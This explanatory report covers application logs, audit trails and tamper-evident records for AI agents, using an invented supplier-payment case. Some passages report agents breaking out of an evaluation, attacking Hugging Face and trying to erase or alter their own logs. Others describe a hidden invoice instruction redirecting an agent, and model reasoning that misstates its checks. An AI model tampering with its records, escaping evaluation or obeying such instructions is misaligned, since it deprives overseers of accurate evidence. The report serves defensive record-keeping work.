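# Application logs, audit trails and tamper-evident evidence of AI agent actions

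## The three kinds of record and what each is for

Application logs, audit trails and tamper-evident records are three kinds of record that may remain after an AI agent has acted, for instance by paying an invoice or sending an email. Engineers read application logs to find out why software failed. People who must answer for an action use an audit trail to establish who did what, when and under whose authority. A tamper-evident record lets an outsider check whether anyone has changed its entries since they were written. A single file can serve all three purposes, but one that serves one purpose well may serve the others badly.

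### The agent, its surroundings and an example

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model produces only text. To pay a supplier, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. A separate program, the *harness*, reads the message, passes the request to a system that can fulfil it, and returns the result to the model as text. The harness usually writes the record of the run as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and normally holds its records.

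In this invented example, a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. After an accounts manager approves an invoice, the agent compares it with the purchase order and calls a payment tool. The harness, which the firm's automation team runs, sends the call to a payment gateway. The gateway is the treasury team's server, and the firm's supplier payments are meant to pass through it. It keeps its own log and instructs the bank, which moves the money and issues a statement. On 4 March, five payments leave the gateway, but the agent's record (the file that the harness writes) holds only four.

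| Gateway reference | Time | Supplier | Amount | In the agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-201 | 09:14 | Packaging firm | €4,150 | Yes |
| G-202 | 10:02 | Haulier | €1,980 | Yes |
| G-203 | 11:37 | Cleaning contractor | €760 | Yes |
| G-204 | 14:20 | Machine-parts maker | €12,400 | Yes |
| G-205 | 16:48 | Office-equipment dealer | €8,600 | No |

The four entries in the agent's record are in order and each matches a real payment, so a reader who has only that file would not suspect a fifth payment. The harness may have sent the fifth payment without recording it, somebody may have deleted the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account to pay the dealer directly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar teaching case, in which an agent's signed log passes verification with three emails in it while the mail gateway shows four. Zhao leaves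 open who was responsible for the fourth email, because people share the account that sent it and no surviving record shows whether the agent or one of them sent it.

### Three readers with different questions

Suppose the gateway did not respond within three seconds when the harness first tried to make the 10:02 payment to the haulier, and the harness's second attempt succeeded. An engineer investigating slow payments needs the response time, error code, number of attempts and software version. The engineer doesn't need the name of the manager who approved the invoice, and the programmer who wrote the payment tool probably never thought to log it.

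An *application log* is a record that helps engineers run and repair software. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes log entries as free or loosely structured text for a developer to read during an incident. The programmer of each part of the software decides what it logs, and there is no guarantee that the entries are complete, consistent or protected against change. This is not a defect for engineers, who may even find the log easier to use if they stop recording successful attempts and keep only the errors.

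The same decision would be a serious problem for an auditor who asks in November why the firm paid €12,400 to the machine-parts maker. The auditor needs to know which agent made the payment, for which invoice, and who approved it. An *audit trail* is a structured, chronological account of who did what, to what, when and under whose authority, which an organisation keeps so that people can be held to account. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) use payments as one of their motivating cases in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They write that traditional logs typically capture the execution event, such as "payment executed", without clearly linking it to the user's intent, the approvals or the steps of delegation. A reader of such a log can see that the payment was made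 but may be unable to verify that anyone had authorised it.

Delegation makes authority harder to trace for agents than for most older software. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Even if all three companies hold flawless logs of their own part, the user cannot tell which agent went wrong, or whom to ask for a refund, unless the records link the request, each handover and the purchase. Authority can also change during the work. A procurement agent that runs for weeks may start under one spending policy and finish under another, so its audit trail has to show which permission was in force at each purchase.

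In the firm's case, the gateway can identify only the account under which the harness connects. If the audit trail recorded only that account name, in a field called "user", it would identify the last link in the chain of delegation but omit the accounts manager. Tallam considers such a record insufficient for agents, because establishing under whose authority an agent acted requires the full chain, from the person who first delegated the task to the program that carried it out.

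A third reader may have all the right fields and still not believe them. Suppose the parts maker disputes the terms under which it received the €12,400, and its lawyers obtain the firm's audit trail. The entry supports the firm's version, but the firm has had the file on its own servers for eight months and could have changed it. The lawyers need a *tamper-evident record*, which is built so that anyone with the right reference value can detect a later change.

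The reference value can be as simple as a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change. If the firm had lodged the hash of its March file with an outside party in March, the lawyers could compute the hash again from the file they received and compare the two. A match would be strong evidence that the files are the same. A mismatch would show that something is different, though a single hash can't show what changed or who changed it. Even with the hash lodged, an administrator can still rewrite the entry or delete the whole file, but cannot produce an altered file that matches the hash.

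Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that conventional logs show what a system recorded, while a fingerprint held outside the system can also show that the retained record has not changed since a defined moment. Brömme adds that the fingerprint does not show who made the record, whether anyone had authorized the action or whether the content is true. The working paper reports no tests of its own, but it was motivated by a real case in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the independent investigation that Brömme cites, there were attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. People who keep records of agents therefore have to consider that the agent, as well as an employee with something to hide, might change them.

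### Purpose and protection

A record's purpose and its protection are separate, and a firm can get either one right without the other. The automation team could link every line of its application log into a hash chain, where each entry includes the hash of the previous one. An outsider with a suitable reference value could then detect an edit to the line about the haulier's time-out. The log would still omit who approved the haulier's invoice, because hashing adds no information about the payment. The finance department could keep an excellent audit trail, with the agent, invoice, approver and time of every payment, but store it in a database table that an administrator can edit. The administrator could then replace the approver's name with one command, and the table would show no sign of the change.

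Guidance on agents often treats logging and tamper evidence as separate work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties auditability to logging or building audit trails "as well as tamper-evidence". Developers are to build the logging that captures an agent's inputs, tool calls and results, while the organisations that deploy the agent are to configure tamper evidence and log protection to suit the setting. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture goes further by making protection optional. It offers attestation, which binds a statement to a cryptographic identity, and a transparency log, which makes it hard to deny later that a record existed. A system may use either, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence has to be for its auditors.

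That choice is sensible if the firm's own finance department is the only reader. It is less sensible once a regulator or an opponent in a dispute wants to see the file, because this kind of protection only covers the period after it is applied. If the firm first lodges a fingerprint in November, it cannot use that fingerprint to show that a record from March was unchanged before then.

### A disputed term

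Writers disagree on whether a record must be tamper-evident to count as an audit trail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary of security terms, drawn from government publications, that gives several definitions of *audit trail*, none of which includes tamper evidence. The fullest describes a chronological record of system activities that is sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from its inception to its results. The glossary's *audit log* entry also omits tamper evidence, and its wording is so similar that the two terms are hard to tell apart. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's catalogue of security controls has a separate control, AU-9, for protecting audit information against unauthorized modification and deletion.

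*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), by contrast, defines an audit trail for a language model as a "chronological, tamper-evident record" of events and governance decisions over the model's life. The record links technical decisions to the people who own and approve them. The paper's list of characteristics is looser than this definition, because it allows entries to be either tamper-evident *or* read-only. A read-only file may be well protected from ordinary staff, but an outsider has to take the operator's word that it was read-only throughout.

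Other sources are stricter or fall somewhere in between. Tallam requires audit records to be tamper-evident and complete, and complains that the dominant practice in production AI systems is to tag a stream of logs for compliance. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for the payment-card industry, treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms and wants the trail to be "independently verifiable", but its definition doesn't prescribe a mechanism. The *audit trail* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary lists six senses, one of which is the destination of the records rather than the records themselves. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, which it calls "logs". Zhao points out that the article doesn't name the records or the writers that would settle a particular claim about an agent.

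There is a decent argument for the strict usage. An audit trail meant to hold an organisation to account achieves little if an organisation that wants to mislead can quietly rewrite it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, makes the case from the reader's side. An outsider who opens the record during a dispute wants to know whether they can believe it without trusting the operator, and adding more fields does not help with that. The developer of a record-checking tool wrote the post, and the Commission has not adopted it as a reading of the law, but the point about the outsider holds regardless.

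The strict usage can mislead readers into assuming the reverse, that any tamper-evident log is an audit trail. Zhao observes that tamper-evident logs are often offered as audit trails, and Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) shows how that assumption can fail. The proposal, an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, defines its trail as a sequence of records produced by an agent and linked by hash chaining. The March 2026 version requires every record after the first in a session to carry the hash of the previous one, but none of the fields it requires in every record identifies the person who approved the action. The firm could therefore follow the format fully for all four of its recorded payments and still leave the auditor's question about the €12,400 unanswered.

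For that reason, this report uses "audit trail" in the NIST sense, with an emphasis on authority, which agents make necessary. A record's content and purpose make it an audit trail, whether or not it is protected. If outsiders can also detect changes to it, it is a tamper-evident audit trail. This usage fits an IETF working-group draft on agent identity, quoted by Zhao, in which audit records "MUST be tamperevident". That requirement would hardly be needed if "audit" already implied it.

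### Integrity and completeness

A record's integrity is easy to confuse with its completeness. *Integrity* means that the recorded entries have not changed since they were written. The firm's record for 4 March has integrity if its four entries still read exactly as the harness wrote them. *Completeness* means that the record contains every relevant action. The 4 March record is incomplete because five payments left the gateway and it has only four entries.

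Some definitions don't make this distinction clearly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports one in which a tamper-evident audit trail makes later modification, deletion "or gaps" detectable. Whether a gap can be detected depends on how it arose. If the harness wrote an entry for the office-equipment dealer and somebody removed it after the firm had lodged a fingerprint of the file, comparing the file with the fingerprint would reveal the change. If the harness never wrote the entry, the fingerprint was taken from a file that listed four payments, and the file will continue to match it.

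"Complete" can also have a narrower meaning. Tallam calls audit records complete by construction, meaning that one record holds the whole decision, including what each part of the security system did to enforce it, instead of spreading it over several logs. This is useful for the four payments in the file. It does not cover an action that never went through the component that makes the decisions and starts the records, which is one way €8,600 could have reached the dealer.

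## What each record contains

Each program involved in a payment has only some of the information about it, so what a record contains depends on which program wrote it. The €12,400 payment to the machine-parts maker, gateway reference G-204, is an example.

### One payment from proposal to result

At 09:52 on 4 March the accounts manager approves the maker's invoice in the firm's accounting software. At 14:20 the model compares the invoice with the purchase order and writes a tool call proposing a payment, with the supplier's name and bank account, the amount and the invoice number. The harness passes this proposal to a *policy service*, a program that applies the firm's rules for the agent, such as "pay only suppliers on the approved list". If the rules allow the payment, an *authorization server* looks up the manager's approval and issues a *grant*, a recorded permission that can name the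 exact action it covers. The harness then sends the request to the gateway, which instructs the bank, and the gateway's reply goes back to the model as text.

| Step | Possible writer of an entry | Information the writer has | Information the writer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Harness | The full tool call, the conversation before it, any reasoning text the model provider returns | Whether the payment will go ahead |
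| Policy check | Policy service | The proposed arguments, the version of the rules, the decision | The conversation that led to the proposal |
| Approval | Accounting software and authorization server | The manager's identity, the invoice, the terms of the grant | Whether anyone uses the grant |
| Execution | Gateway | The harness's account, the payee's bank account, the amount, the time | Who approved the payment |
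| Result | Bank, gateway and harness | Bank: whether the money moved. Gateway: the bank's reply. Harness: the gateway's reply | Bank: that an agent was involved at all |

The harness records the widest range of information, but much of it is second-hand. It has the approval only as a reference number from another system, and the result only as the gateway reported it. If the gateway replies "accepted" and the bank rejects the payment an hour later because the maker has closed its account, a harness entry marked "success" accurately records the reply but not the outcome of the payment. The gateway's log is good evidence of what went to the bank, but it contains nothing about authority because the gateway is older than the agent and does not request the grant.

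In the August 2026 revision of the Agent Audit Trail draft, Sharif added a required field that records whether the harness, or whatever else keeps the record, wrote an entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can document a payment but cannot show that a policy check took place before the money moved. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the revision requires an entry before any action that moves money and expects another afterwards. The program that writes the entry also fills in the timing field, so a badly built harness could write "before" after the event. The draft forbids this, but a reader could not detect it from the field alone.

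### Three entries for the same payment

A programmer who wanted to know how well the payment tool was performing might have the harness write this line to the application log:

```
14:20:07 INFO pay_supplier ok attempts=1 time=1840ms ref=G-204
```

An engineer can tell from the record that the tool worked on the first attempt and took just under two seconds, but the record doesn't include who received the money, how much it was or who approved it. An auditor could use the gateway reference to find the payee and amount if the treasury team still has the gateway's log for March.

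An audit-trail entry for the same payment might look like this:

```
time           2026-03-04 14:20:07
agent          supplier-payments, version 3.2, model M-7
acting for     accounts manager, staff no. 118
session        S-0304-07
tool           pay_supplier
arguments      payee: machine-parts maker, account ending 4471
               amount: 12,400.00 EUR
               invoice: MP-3391
policy         payment rules, version 12: allowed
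approval       AP-5520, staff no. 118, 09:52
grant          GR-880
result         accepted by gateway, reference G-204
parent action  none
```

The entry covers most of what the auditor wants to know, but an administrator could have changed it since March, or the harness could have attached the wrong approval when writing it. The auditor would need the accounting software's own record to confirm that AP-5520 exists and covers this invoice, and the bank statement to confirm that the money moved.

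The next entry is tamper-evident and has hashes in place of the details:

```
entry          31
time           2026-03-04 14:20:07
agent          supplier-payments, version 3.2
session        S-0304-07
tool           pay_supplier
arguments      hash 5b1e...c07a
outcome        success
previous entry hash e2d4...913f
```

If the firm later produces the payee, amount and invoice number, an outsider can check them against the hash. The outsider must write them in exactly the same form as the harness did, because "12,400.00" and "12400" give different hashes. If the firm has lost the details or refuses to hand them over, the entry shows little more than that the agent called the payment tool at 14:20. The hash also doesn't guarantee secrecy, because someone who knows the firm's suppliers and invoice numbers could hash likely combinations until one matches.

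The firm leaves out the details for privacy. The records would still be tamper-evident if the firm chained the whole audit-trail entry, with the payee and amount in plain text.

### The fields that agents make necessary

An auditor of ordinary payment software would recognise most fields in the audit-trail entry, but several need more care when a language model chooses the action.

The agent's *version* is one of these. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, written instructions, tools and harness software. Sharif's draft requires the agent's identifier and software version, but makes the model's name optional. If the automation team had switched to a new model in February and left the harness alone, the required fields would be identical before and after the switch. The draft partly makes up for this by recommending that the first entry of each session include a hash of the agent's configuration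 and a list of its enabled tools. The *session* identifier, which groups the entries from one run, connects the payment to that configuration. It also lets an auditor check whether the agent opened the purchase order before it paid.

The record also has to identify the agent and the person it acts for separately. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a general checklist, lists the "User or agent ID" behind each action. The "or" allows a record with only one of the two identifiers, which is not enough for a delegated payment because the auditor cannot tell whether the manager made it personally or the agent made it on her behalf.

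The *arguments* should be the exact values sent to the tool. If a harness stores only the model's closing summary, such as "I have paid the machine-parts invoice", the record won't show whether the model entered the wrong amount or used an old bank account. Some harnesses correct or complete the model's proposed arguments before sending them. In that case the record needs both versions so that an investigator can tell whether the model or the harness introduced an error. The record includes the *policy version* because the rules can change between one payment and the next, as with the long-running procurement agent.

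An *approval* is the manager's decision, and a *grant* is the permission that the authorization server issues because of it. Many agent programs pause before a sensitive step and ask the user to click "confirm". *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, states that such a click does not by itself amount to authorization, and that the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server before it goes ahead. The server might, for example, send a request to the manager's phone, so that her answer reaches the server without passing through the agent. An auditor who finds only "user confirmed" in the harness's file has no evidence of the approval beyond the harness's own record. Checking an approval against a grant is a separate audit test.

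The grant field should contain an identifier for the permission, not the permission itself. Software usually carries a grant as a *token*, a piece of data that the receiving service accepts as proof of permission. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump could use it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger amount, so they recommend logging the token's identifier or hash instead. They also describe a narrower *transaction token*, which is tied to one transaction and its details, so nobody can reuse it with a different amount. An auditor would learn much more from a reference to such a token than from a reference to a general permission to make payments.

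The *result* should include the other system's reference, here G-204. Without it, an auditor would have to match the two logs by time and amount, which could be ambiguous because a firm may well pay the same amount twice in a day.

The last field, *parent action*, records delegation between agents. Suppose the payments agent asks a second agent to check the maker's bank details. The second agent's entries should point back to the payment that prompted the check, or they will look like an unexplained search of a supplier's account. Despite its name, `parent_record_id` in Sharif's draft identifies the previous entry in the file, not the action that caused the current one. The draft has a separate type of entry for delegation, which contains the receiving agent's identifier and a hash of the task. If the work splits into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, and the delegation entry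 has to reference it. These identifiers make it possible to link request, handover and purchase, as Kühlewind and Birkholz call for.

### Why the recipient and amount are indispensable

The manager approved a specific payment of €12,400 to the machine-parts maker for invoice MP-3391. If the harness had recorded only that the payment tool succeeded under approval AP-5520, the entry would be the same whether the agent had paid €12,400 to the maker, €21,400 to the maker, or €12,400 to a fraudster whose bank details appeared on the invoice. She approved only the first. Adding her name, the time of her decision or the policy version would not distinguish the three cases, because those details could also be identical in all of them.

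The worked example in Sharif's draft consists of six entries for a transfer of £500: the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, a decision, the payment and the end of the session. The payment entry has only a hash of its parameters, and no entry names the recipient. The £500 appears in the decision entry, in a field that the draft defines as the estimated cost of an action, with computing and API calls as examples of sub-costs. The decision is labelled "approve", but the draft uses this kind of entry for decisions that the agent makes autonomously, and the example gives a confidence score of 0.97 instead of a person's name. An auditor could confirm that the six entries link up correctly and still not know who received the money or whether a person had agreed to the payment.

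The draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the audit trail. An implementer who needs them for debugging must keep them in a separate system, linked by the entry's identifier. For a payments agent, that system would hold the facts an auditor most needs, but the draft lets the implementer decide whether to create it.

If the authorization server had recorded a hash of the exact arguments that the manager approved, and the payment entry had the same hash, the auditor would have good evidence that the arguments matched, without needing to see them. This would only work if both programs wrote the arguments in the same form before hashing them, and if the manager saw the real payee and amount when she approved them.

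### What current specifications ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data engineers use to monitor software. Its conventions for generative AI describe a run as a tree of timed steps, or *spans*, with a span for each call to a model or tool. In the versions from 2025, which the project still labelled as in development, a tool span included the tool's name by default, but its arguments and result were opt-in. Prompts and model replies, which can be very long and contain sensitive information, were also opt-in. A firm that kept those defaults could see that the payment tool ran at 14:20 and how long it took, but not whom it paid. The tree also records which step led to which, and this helps with tracing delegation. But the conventions are meant for monitoring, and operators often keep only a sample of their spans for that purpose. The 2025 versions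 also had no dedicated fields for a manager's approval or a grant.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is closer to an audit record in purpose. The August 2026 revision requires twelve fields in every entry:

- identifiers for the entry, the previous entry, the agent and the session
- the time, the agent's version, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
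- a "trust level" for how well others have verified the agent's identity
- the hash of the previous entry

A tool call entry must also include the tool's name and a hash of its parameters. The policy reference is an optional field in decision entries. A person can appear as the target of an escalation. Someone who intervened in an action or overrode it can also appear, preferably under a pseudonym. There is no field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts or for someone who approved the action as proposed.

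The draft is an individual submission, so it has little formal standing. No IETF publication stream had taken it up when Sharif published the first version in March. Its cover says "Standards Track" because that is the status Sharif hopes it will get. The August text expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is further along in the IETF's process. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for software workloads, has adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Kasselman and colleagues last revised the text under its old name in July 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which can still change a great deal and may never become an RFC, the IETF's final form of publication.

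The draft by Kasselman and colleagues bases its approach to records on permissions. Section 11 of the July text requires organisations to keep enough information to "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution". The draft also requires durable, tamper-evident audit logs that cover authorization decisions and any later corrective action, such as withdrawing access. It builds on OAuth, a widely used system for delegated access, whose tokens already carry several of the fields an auditor needs. In a token, `client_id` identifies the agent, `sub` the user or system it acts for, `aud` the service that may accept the token, and `scope` the access it allows. A log of authorization decisions could therefore connect the agent to the accounts manager, which the required fields of Sharif's format do not do.

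Neither IETF draft would be enough for the supplier payments without additions. The firm could use Sharif's format to record the sequence of actions and take the identities and grant from the authorization server, but it would still have to decide to keep the payee and amount in readable form.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers probably falls outside this category. The article is still worth knowing because sellers of logging products often refer to it and because its requirements differ from those of a payments audit.

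VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association, lists three purposes for the automatic logs that the article requires over a system's lifetime. The logs should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after the product is on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must cover at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

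Sharif's compliance checklist presents those four biometric items as general requirements. It then matches "reference database" to the agent's identifier, software version and model name, but in the law, the term refers to the database against which a system checks input such as a face. A firm should not rely on this checklist to show that it complies.

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft includes error codes and severity, failed operations and retries, escalation to people, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft does not impose a fixed format. Much of this information would help the engineer looking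 into the slow payment to the haulier more than the auditor looking into the €12,400.

The European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), builds on the international standard and relates it to the AI Act. It is primarily for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. It interprets *traceability* under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could pass this check even if it had paid an invoice that nobody approved.

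The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change "which does not occur", so a payment that the manager approved but the agent never made would count as something to log. The draft also defines *integrity* as "accuracy and completeness", following an older information-security standard. Under that definition, the firm's four-entry record lacks integrity because it is incomplete, even if nobody has altered it since the harness wrote it. The word can also mean only that a record is unaltered, so it helps to check which meaning the writer of a compliance report had in mind.

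Sources give different stages for ISO/IEC 24970, mainly because they date from different months. ISO/IEC put a draft to a vote between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, and VDE's summary describes that version. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the text had just reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was final. Sharif's draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on life-cycle processes, which is wrong about both its subject and its date. A final draft goes to one last vote, so publication could follow fairly quickly. Anyone who wants to claim conformity should first check with ISO whether the standard has been published.

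The European standard is further behind. It entered public enquiry, when national bodies comment, on 28 May 2026, and CEN lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. On that timetable it will still be a draft in December 2026. It is also listed as not yet harmonised, so a company that follows it is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they call a tool. For G-204, the text might read, "The invoice matches the purchase order and the supplier is on the approved list, so I will pay it." Writers disagree on whether a record should include this reasoning.

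TechTarget says an audit log should track the model's reasoning, along with the data, rules and outside resources behind a decision. Another draft submitted to the IETF describes a format for "verifiable agent conversation records" that also has a place for reasoning traces. The best reason to keep these traces is that they can help investigators find out why an agent did something odd. Suppose the invoice from the office-equipment dealer had contained a hidden line telling the agent to pay at once and skip the purchase order. The tool call would show only a payment, but the reasoning might mention the instruction and point the investigator to the invoice.

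Sharif's draft, by contrast, allows only an optional hash of the reasoning in the audit trail. Privacy is the draft's main concern, and reasoning text can easily repeat personal details from emails and contracts that would not appear in any other field. The text can also be long, and some model providers return only a summary, so the harness may not have the original to record.

A more basic objection is that the reasoning may not be true. The model generated it, and the harness cannot check that it describes what led to the payment. A model can write "the invoice matches the purchase order" without having opened the purchase order. An auditor who accepts that sentence as evidence of a check is relying on the agent's own account of its conduct. The entries for the agent's tool calls are better evidence, because they show whether it retrieved the purchase order.

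A payment is also authorized only if the manager approved it and the grant covers it, however good or bad the model's reasoning is. For a payments agent, it makes sense to store the reasoning separately with tighter access, label it as the model's statement, and put its hash in the audit trail. Investigators can then use the reasoning as a lead, and the firm can delete it earlier than the record of who was paid.

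## Who can write, change or delete each record

The audit-trail entry for G-204 gives the amount as €12,400.00. How far an auditor can rely on that figure depends partly on who wrote the entry and who could have changed it since 14:20 on 4 March. Zhao therefore wants anyone who makes a claim about an agent to name the writer of each record that supports the claim.

### The parties and their permissions

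In the simplest arrangement, the harness adds its entries to a file on a server that the automation team runs. Several parties have some control over that file.

The agent has the least control over the record, as long as its only tools are for reading invoices and making payments. It can then influence the record only through the arguments it passes to those tools, which the harness copies into the record.

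The *harness* adds every entry. It can usually overwrite old ones too, because an operating system's ordinary write permission allows both. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks, and the best three keep an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. An outsider still has to trust the harness that writes the log.

The *developer* decides what the harness records, and can stop it from recording the payee by changing a line or two of code. The record will not mention that change, although the code's version history should show who made it. If the firm bought the harness, the developer works for a *software vendor*, and an update could change what the harness records without anyone at the firm choosing that. A vendor that also hosts the harness holds the file as well.

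The *log administrator* manages the server or database that stores the log entries, and can edit or delete them. If the log is a plain file, the only sign of an edit may be the last-modified time, which an administrator can change back. If the firm rents the server, the *owner of the cloud account* has more authority than the administrator and can grant or revoke permissions or delete the server.

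The *model provider* receives every request to the model and may keep a copy that nobody at the firm can edit. The provider decides how long to keep it. In one set of experiments by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness. For G-204, such a copy would show the payment that the model proposed and whatever result the harness then returned to the model, but not what the gateway sent to the bank.

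| Record | Who adds entries | Who can edit or delete them | Who can switch recording off | Does the act leave an entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application log in a file | Harness and other programs | Anyone with write access to the file, which may include the agent | Developer, server administrator | Usually not |
| Audit trail in a database | Harness | Database administrator, and the harness if its account allows edits | Developer, database administrator | Only if the database logs administrators' commands |
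| Tamper-evident record | Harness or a separate recorder | Whoever can edit or delete files in the storage underneath | Developer, administrator of the recorder | An edit causes a mismatch with a reference value held elsewhere; switching off may leave nothing |

Switching recording off can be harder to notice than editing a record. If recording had been off from 16:30 to 17:00 on 4 March, the agent's record would be empty for that half hour, including 16:48, when the payment to the office-equipment dealer left the gateway. The record would look the same if the agent had been idle.

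### An agent that can reach its own record

Some agents have a command line, a tool that runs almost any command the model writes. The firm might add one so that its agent can convert scanned invoices into text. Operating systems generally grant permission to change a file based on the user account making the request. The harness needs permission to write to the record, so if the agent's commands run under the same account, they have that permission too.

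*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple structured text file, which malicious tools or *skills* (add-on packages of instructions and code) can overwrite. An agent could also delete records by accident. For example, a command to free disk space could remove last month's log along with the temporary files.

In its 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that the models involved sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. It also says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors saw.

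*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, wants logging that resists tampering by the agent systems. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over an agent can also erase the evidence of it.

The first remedy is to run the agent's commands under a separate user account that cannot access the folder with the record. The firm can also set an *append-only* attribute on the file, so that the operating system accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones. On Linux, an administrator can remove that attribute, so it offers little protection if the agent's commands run with administrator rights.

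### Separate accounts and separate duties

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no single person can both carry it out and cover it up. Finance departments do this when one person approves a payment and another makes it. Zhao points out that agents often undermine this separation by recording their own approvals.

By the same principle, the people who run the agent should not administer the record of what it did. The firm could leave the harness with the automation team and give the log to its IT security team. Treasury already runs the gateway. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, and counts a gateway or authorization server as an independent writer only if it is outside that party's control. A head of IT with administrator rights over both the harness and the gateway would weaken that independence, even if separate teams run them.

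Cloud providers offer a technical version of this separation. CloudTrail, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), records what people and programs do in a customer's cloud accounts, such as creating a user or deleting a server. It would not record the €12,400 payment, which goes through the firm's own gateway, but it can show who changed the systems that hold the payment records. A company with several accounts can create an *organization trail* from a central management account to cover all the others, called member accounts. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, users in member accounts can see this trail but cannot delete it, turn logging on or off, or change which events it records. By default, AWS doesn't give them access to the log files either.

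If the harness runs in a member account, the automation team cannot stop the trail's logging, but users in the management account can turn it off from the trail's details page. They can also delete the trail. AWS's *Deleting a trail with the CloudTrail console* warns that deleting an organization trail removes it from every member account and cannot be undone. In both cases, the log files already in storage remain. The trail's owner also chooses what it records. AWS's *Creating a trail for your organization in the console* explains that the owner can record only events that read data or only those that change something, and can exclude events from the encryption-key service.

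Switching off a trail leaves an entry because the command to stop logging is itself logged. Security teams can set an alarm for this command using detection.fyi's ready-made rule, *AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended*, which directs investigators to the identity and network address behind it. AWS recommends restricting permission to stop or delete a trail to emergency roles held by the people responsible for logging.

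AWS also keeps a record that the customer does not have to set up. *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes an "immutable" history of the past 90 days of management events, which are mostly changes to an account's resources. A command issued on 4 March to stop logging would stay in that history until early June. An auditor who looked for it in November would find it only if the firm had saved a copy. AWS also warns that the history is not permanent and does not include every type of event.

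Separation of duties is hard for a small firm, where the person who built the agent may also be the only administrator. It also fails if two people collude. In either case, the firm would need an outside party to hold a copy of the record, or at least a reference value to check it against.

### Sending entries away and accepting only additions

The harness can send a copy of each entry to another team's system immediately after writing it. An intruder who breaks into the harness's server at 15:00 could then change the local entry for G-204 but not the copy sent at 14:20. If the harness sends entries in hourly batches instead, the intruder has up to an hour to change an entry before it is sent.

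The firm also has to decide what the harness does when the receiving system is down. Pausing supplier payments until the connection returns is safer for the record, but suppliers have to wait for their money. If the harness keeps paying them, it has to store its entries locally for a while, where they are exposed to tampering again. Brömme suggests append-only local buffers for this, and independent monitoring of the system that collects the evidence.

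The copy also creates a risk. A complete log may contain personal data, the full task and details of the agent's permissions, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as a high-value target for attackers. It therefore matters who can read the copy, as well as who can change it.

The receiving system should offer the harness an *append-only interface*, with a command to add an entry and no command to edit or delete one. If the bank rejects a payment an hour after the gateway accepted it, the harness adds a second entry with the rejection and leaves the first unchanged. This restricts everyone who uses the interface, but the administrator of the underlying database can still edit or delete entries directly.

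Entries can also disappear without anyone deleting them. In the tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 9.66% of records were lost when two programs wrote to one ledger at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did, and the system raised no error. A firm with several agents should therefore have one service that accepts entries and writes them one at a time, instead of letting every harness write to a shared file.

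### Write-once storage and its modes

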